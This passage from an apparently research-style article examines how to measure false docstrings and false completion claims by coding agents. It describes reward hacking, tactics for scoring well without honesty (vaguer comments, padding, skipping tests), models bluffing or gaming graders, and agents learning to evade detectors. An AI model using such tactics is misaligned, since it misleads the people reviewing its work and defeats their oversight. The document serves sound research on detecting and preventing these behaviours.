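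Fiedler got the best results from a method called PPI++, which uses a separate set of human labels for each model. For docstrings, it would start from the share of false text that people found in a sample of one agent's functions, and adjust that share using the detector's flags:

estimate = share in the human sample + λ × (flag rate overall − flag rate in the human sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the detector gets worse, so a bad detector does little harm. For the detector in the example, λ would be about 0.28. If people found false text in 6% of a sample of an agent's functions, and the detector flagged 15% of that sample but 13.5% of all the agent's functions, the estimate would be 0.06 + 0.28 × (0.135 − 0.15), or about 5.6%. In Fiedler's biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at about 15 points instead of 4.8.

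Differences between programming languages can also distort comparisons between agents. Java functions declare their return types and Python functions often don't, so a detector may make different mistakes in each language. If one agent writes mostly Java and another mostly Python, their overall rates of false names and comments aren't comparable, even if the detector makes the same mistakes on both agents' code within each language. Researchers should compare agents on the same tasks in the same language, and hand-check a sample of each agent's code in every language they want to rank it in.

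### Scoring well without being honest

An agent can lower its false-claim rate without telling readers anything more truthful about its code:

| Tactic | Effect on the scores | Measure that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Write fewer comments | Fewer claims that could be false | Coverage |
| Write vaguer comments | No input contradicts them | Specificity |
| Restate the code line by line | Many easy true claims | Usefulness |
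| Describe a bad shortcut accurately | Every claim is true | Task success |
| Avoid testing the code | Less evidence against false claims | Share of functions the agent ran |

Coverage is the share of functions whose names and comments state what a caller needs to know, such as the result, the errors and any changes to stored data. Some small functions need no docstring, so it is more useful to compare agents doing the same tasks. An agent that writes no comments still has to name its functions, but it can choose vague names like `process_data`.

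One could measure a description's specificity by making small changes to the function and counting how many of the altered versions the description rules out. For example, a version that ignores the message would contradict "Return True only if the signature matches the message and key" but not "Handles signatures", which fits almost any version.

Restating the code is harder to catch because the restatement is true and specific. It also lowers the false-claim rate. If one of an agent's ten claims is false, the rate is 10%, but adding 40 true remarks such as "returns the result" reduces it to 2%. Reporting false claims per function as well would prevent this, because padding doesn't change that number.

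Arman and Molybog found that a description that only restates the code doesn't help a reader who can see the code. For a 423-line file with such a description, an agent succeeded with or without it. The description did help when it contained information missing from the code. In another test, the agent had to extend an access-control program whose rules were meant to apply in order of priority. Only the description stated this, because the existing code simply used the first rule that matched. The agent failed all three attempts without the description and succeeded in all three with it. Two other small programs gave the same result.

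A 38-word description and a 664-word description helped the agent equally when they contained the same five facts, while a description with only three of the facts gave the agent only those three. A usefulness score should therefore measure what a reader can do with the text rather than its length. For example, a fresh model could try to predict the function's results for several inputs from only its name and docstring. This test would also catch half-truths such as "Return True if the signature is valid."

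Arman and Molybog also propose a round-trip score, which resembles Documentary's test of rebuilding code from a docstring. The score measures completeness well but does little to catch descriptions that only restate the code, because a line-by-line paraphrase is the easiest description to rebuild code from. Across the eleven files they tested, the rebuilt version tended to do better when the description was longer relative to its code (a correlation of 0.88).

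If an agent is asked for a signature check but writes `return True`, names the function `accept_any_signature` and reports the problem, it has been honest and should score well on the false-claim rate. But it hasn't built the check, which hidden tests of the requested feature will show. Researchers should report the test results next to the honesty scores without combining them, because good code could make up for false descriptions in a combined score.

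Yang and colleagues suggest testing whether a scoring system separates task success from honest reporting by giving it three reports about the same work: one that overstates it, one that is faithful and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same score for task success but different scores for reporting. The third report matters because a score that only penalizes false claims encourages agents to leave things out. In one session they studied, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had missed one. Withdrawing the whole claim would have avoided the error but hidden the work the agent had done. The equivalent test for `verify_signature` would compare the original docstring with "Placeholder that accepts every signature" and "May not handle all signatures correctly". Only the "Placeholder" docstring should score well, because the "May not" version is true but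 doesn't tell readers that the function does no checking at all.

The last tactic in the table exploits the evidence share, because an agent that never runs a complicated function never sees it fail. Recording how many functions the agent ran before describing them would show whether it had tried to find out if they worked.

### Giving agents somewhere to report a problem

An agent that can't complete its task may write a false description partly because it sees no acceptable alternative. In an experiment published in August 2026, Gomez tested whether a channel for reporting defects turns reward hacking into disclosure. Eight models worked on nine programming problems with faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or contained wrong data. Some agents had a tool for sending a structured report to a human reviewer, some had a written policy against reward hacking, some had both and some had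 neither. A further group had only a brief instruction in the prompt. Each group made 360 attempts:

| What the agents had | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Brief instruction | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking, while two Gemini models still hacked in some attempts. Agents with both solved about as many problems as agents with neither (52.5% and 50.6%), so they weren't just giving up. They used the tool in 26.4% of attempts, compared with 16.4% for the tool alone, and no attempt under the policy that included a report involved hacking. Of the 154 reports agents sent, 153 named the actual defect.

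The policy prohibits "Writing comments or documentation that describe intended rather than actual behaviour." An agent does this when it writes a docstring for a plan and then abandons the plan. But Gomez counted only hardcoded answers for particular inputs and changes to the test files, so the results don't show whether the agents' comments became more truthful. An agent could have stopped doing both while still describing unfinished functions as finished. Repeating the experiment and scoring the docstrings would settle this.

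The experiment can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of the advice that came with it. The prompt told agents that reporting a problem is "always preferable to gaming the tests", and agents with both the tool and the policy got slightly different instructions from the other groups. Hacking rates also varied widely across the nine problems. Without the tool or the policy, agents hacked in 2.5% of attempts on one problem and 77.5% on another.

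The result means that an agent's honesty score will depend on its surroundings. A company that gives its agents a reporting tool could get better scores than a competitor with the same model. Researchers could run every agent with and without such a tool. If false docstrings became rarer with the tool, agents had probably been writing some of them to get out of tasks they couldn't finish.

### What graders pay for

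Training can make false claims more common if the grader rewards them. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer science questions, and a language model judge scored the answers against a list of criteria. After one form of training, 75.2% of the answers contained phrases that praised the answer's own correctness or compliance. One answer, at least 7,000 words long, included the claim that it "meets the rubric criteria", and the judge gave it full marks. When Wang and colleagues told the judge not to give credit for such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. With their own training method, only 1.7% of answers contained such phrases, and the same instruction barely changed the score. These weren't coding tasks, but a docstring with a false claim about a cryptographic check could impress a careless grader in the same way.

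Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out when a reward of this kind teaches a model to bluff. Their model reads a program and calls it either correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm that. Nothing confirms "correct", so the reward pays a fixed amount *b* for it, even when the program has a bug. A confirmed bug pays *r*. If the model's bug reports succeed with probability *p*, then on a buggy program an honest attempt earns *pr* on average and a bluff always earns *b*. To a first approximation, training favours honesty when

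*pr* / *b* > 1

If 70% of the bug reports succeed, the reward for a confirmed bug has to be at least 1.43 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". In experiments with small models, no run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, while most runs well below it did. In one set of logic tasks, a simple analysis of the model's internal activity could still identify the right verdict after the model had stopped giving it. So the model had apparently learned to give a false verdict while still representing the right one internally.

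Rewarding honesty too heavily caused the opposite error. When *pr* was three times *b*, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Similarly, an agent rewarded heavily for admitting to placeholders might start labelling working functions as placeholders. The false-claim rate would detect this, because a false confession is also a mismatch.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a deception rate of 47% for o3 on coding tasks with an obstacle that the agent couldn't remove. The rate was 17% for the next model, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting failure. The two models also differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole improvement. OpenAI also warns that models may learn to trick fallible graders.

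*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a late version from the o3 line on documents where the grader wanted tasks completed but OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. On a task it couldn't complete honestly, the model considered saying so, reasoned that the grader would run tests and fail it, and chose to complete the task anyway.

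Besides rewards for work that looks complete, Smyth and colleagues offer another possible explanation for false claims of completion, which is that the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always did what it claimed. In that case, training never taught it the difference between finishing and claiming to have finished, and the false claims appear only when the work gets hard. This explanation fits docstrings well. Most functions named `verify_signature` that an agent wrote in training probably did verify signatures, so it may never have had to choose between the usual docstring and a true one.

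### Keeping the measure out of training

A company that finds false docstrings in its agent's code will want to train the agent to stop writing them, and the detector is an obvious source of rewards. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. The detector in the example misses 100 of the 500 functions with false text. After training, the agent might stop writing the false text that the detector catches in the other 400, which would lower the true rate to 1%. Or it might still write false text in all 500, but in a form that the detector misses, which would leave the true rate at 5%. In both cases, almost all the flags would be false alarms and the corrected rate would be zero. The difference would show up only if people checked the unflagged functions or tests ran them.

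The company could train the agent with rewards from a detector that only reads text, and base the published score on tests and human checks that never affect training. Tests suit measurement because rewording a docstring can fool a reader but doesn't change what the function returns. The separation won't be complete, though. If the company builds ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the best score, it has still selected for whatever raises the score.

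Secrecy helps with some parts of the measure. Smyth and colleagues don't publish the files and planted defects of OverclaimBench, because future models could train on them and recognize the defects. They plan to share them with vetted researchers who agree not to use them for training. A measure of docstrings needs a secret test set less, since it can use new tasks each time. But its method can't stay secret, and models may come to recognize it. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how their work would be graded as one kind of training went on. An agent that expects someone to check its docstrings may write them more carefully than usual, so researchers should also sample code from ordinary work.

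Researchers could also train honesty in other tasks, without basing any reward on docstrings. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. Researchers could score an agent's docstrings before and after such training. If the docstrings became more truthful while the agent's programming ability stayed the same, the training would have made the agent more honest in docstrings too.
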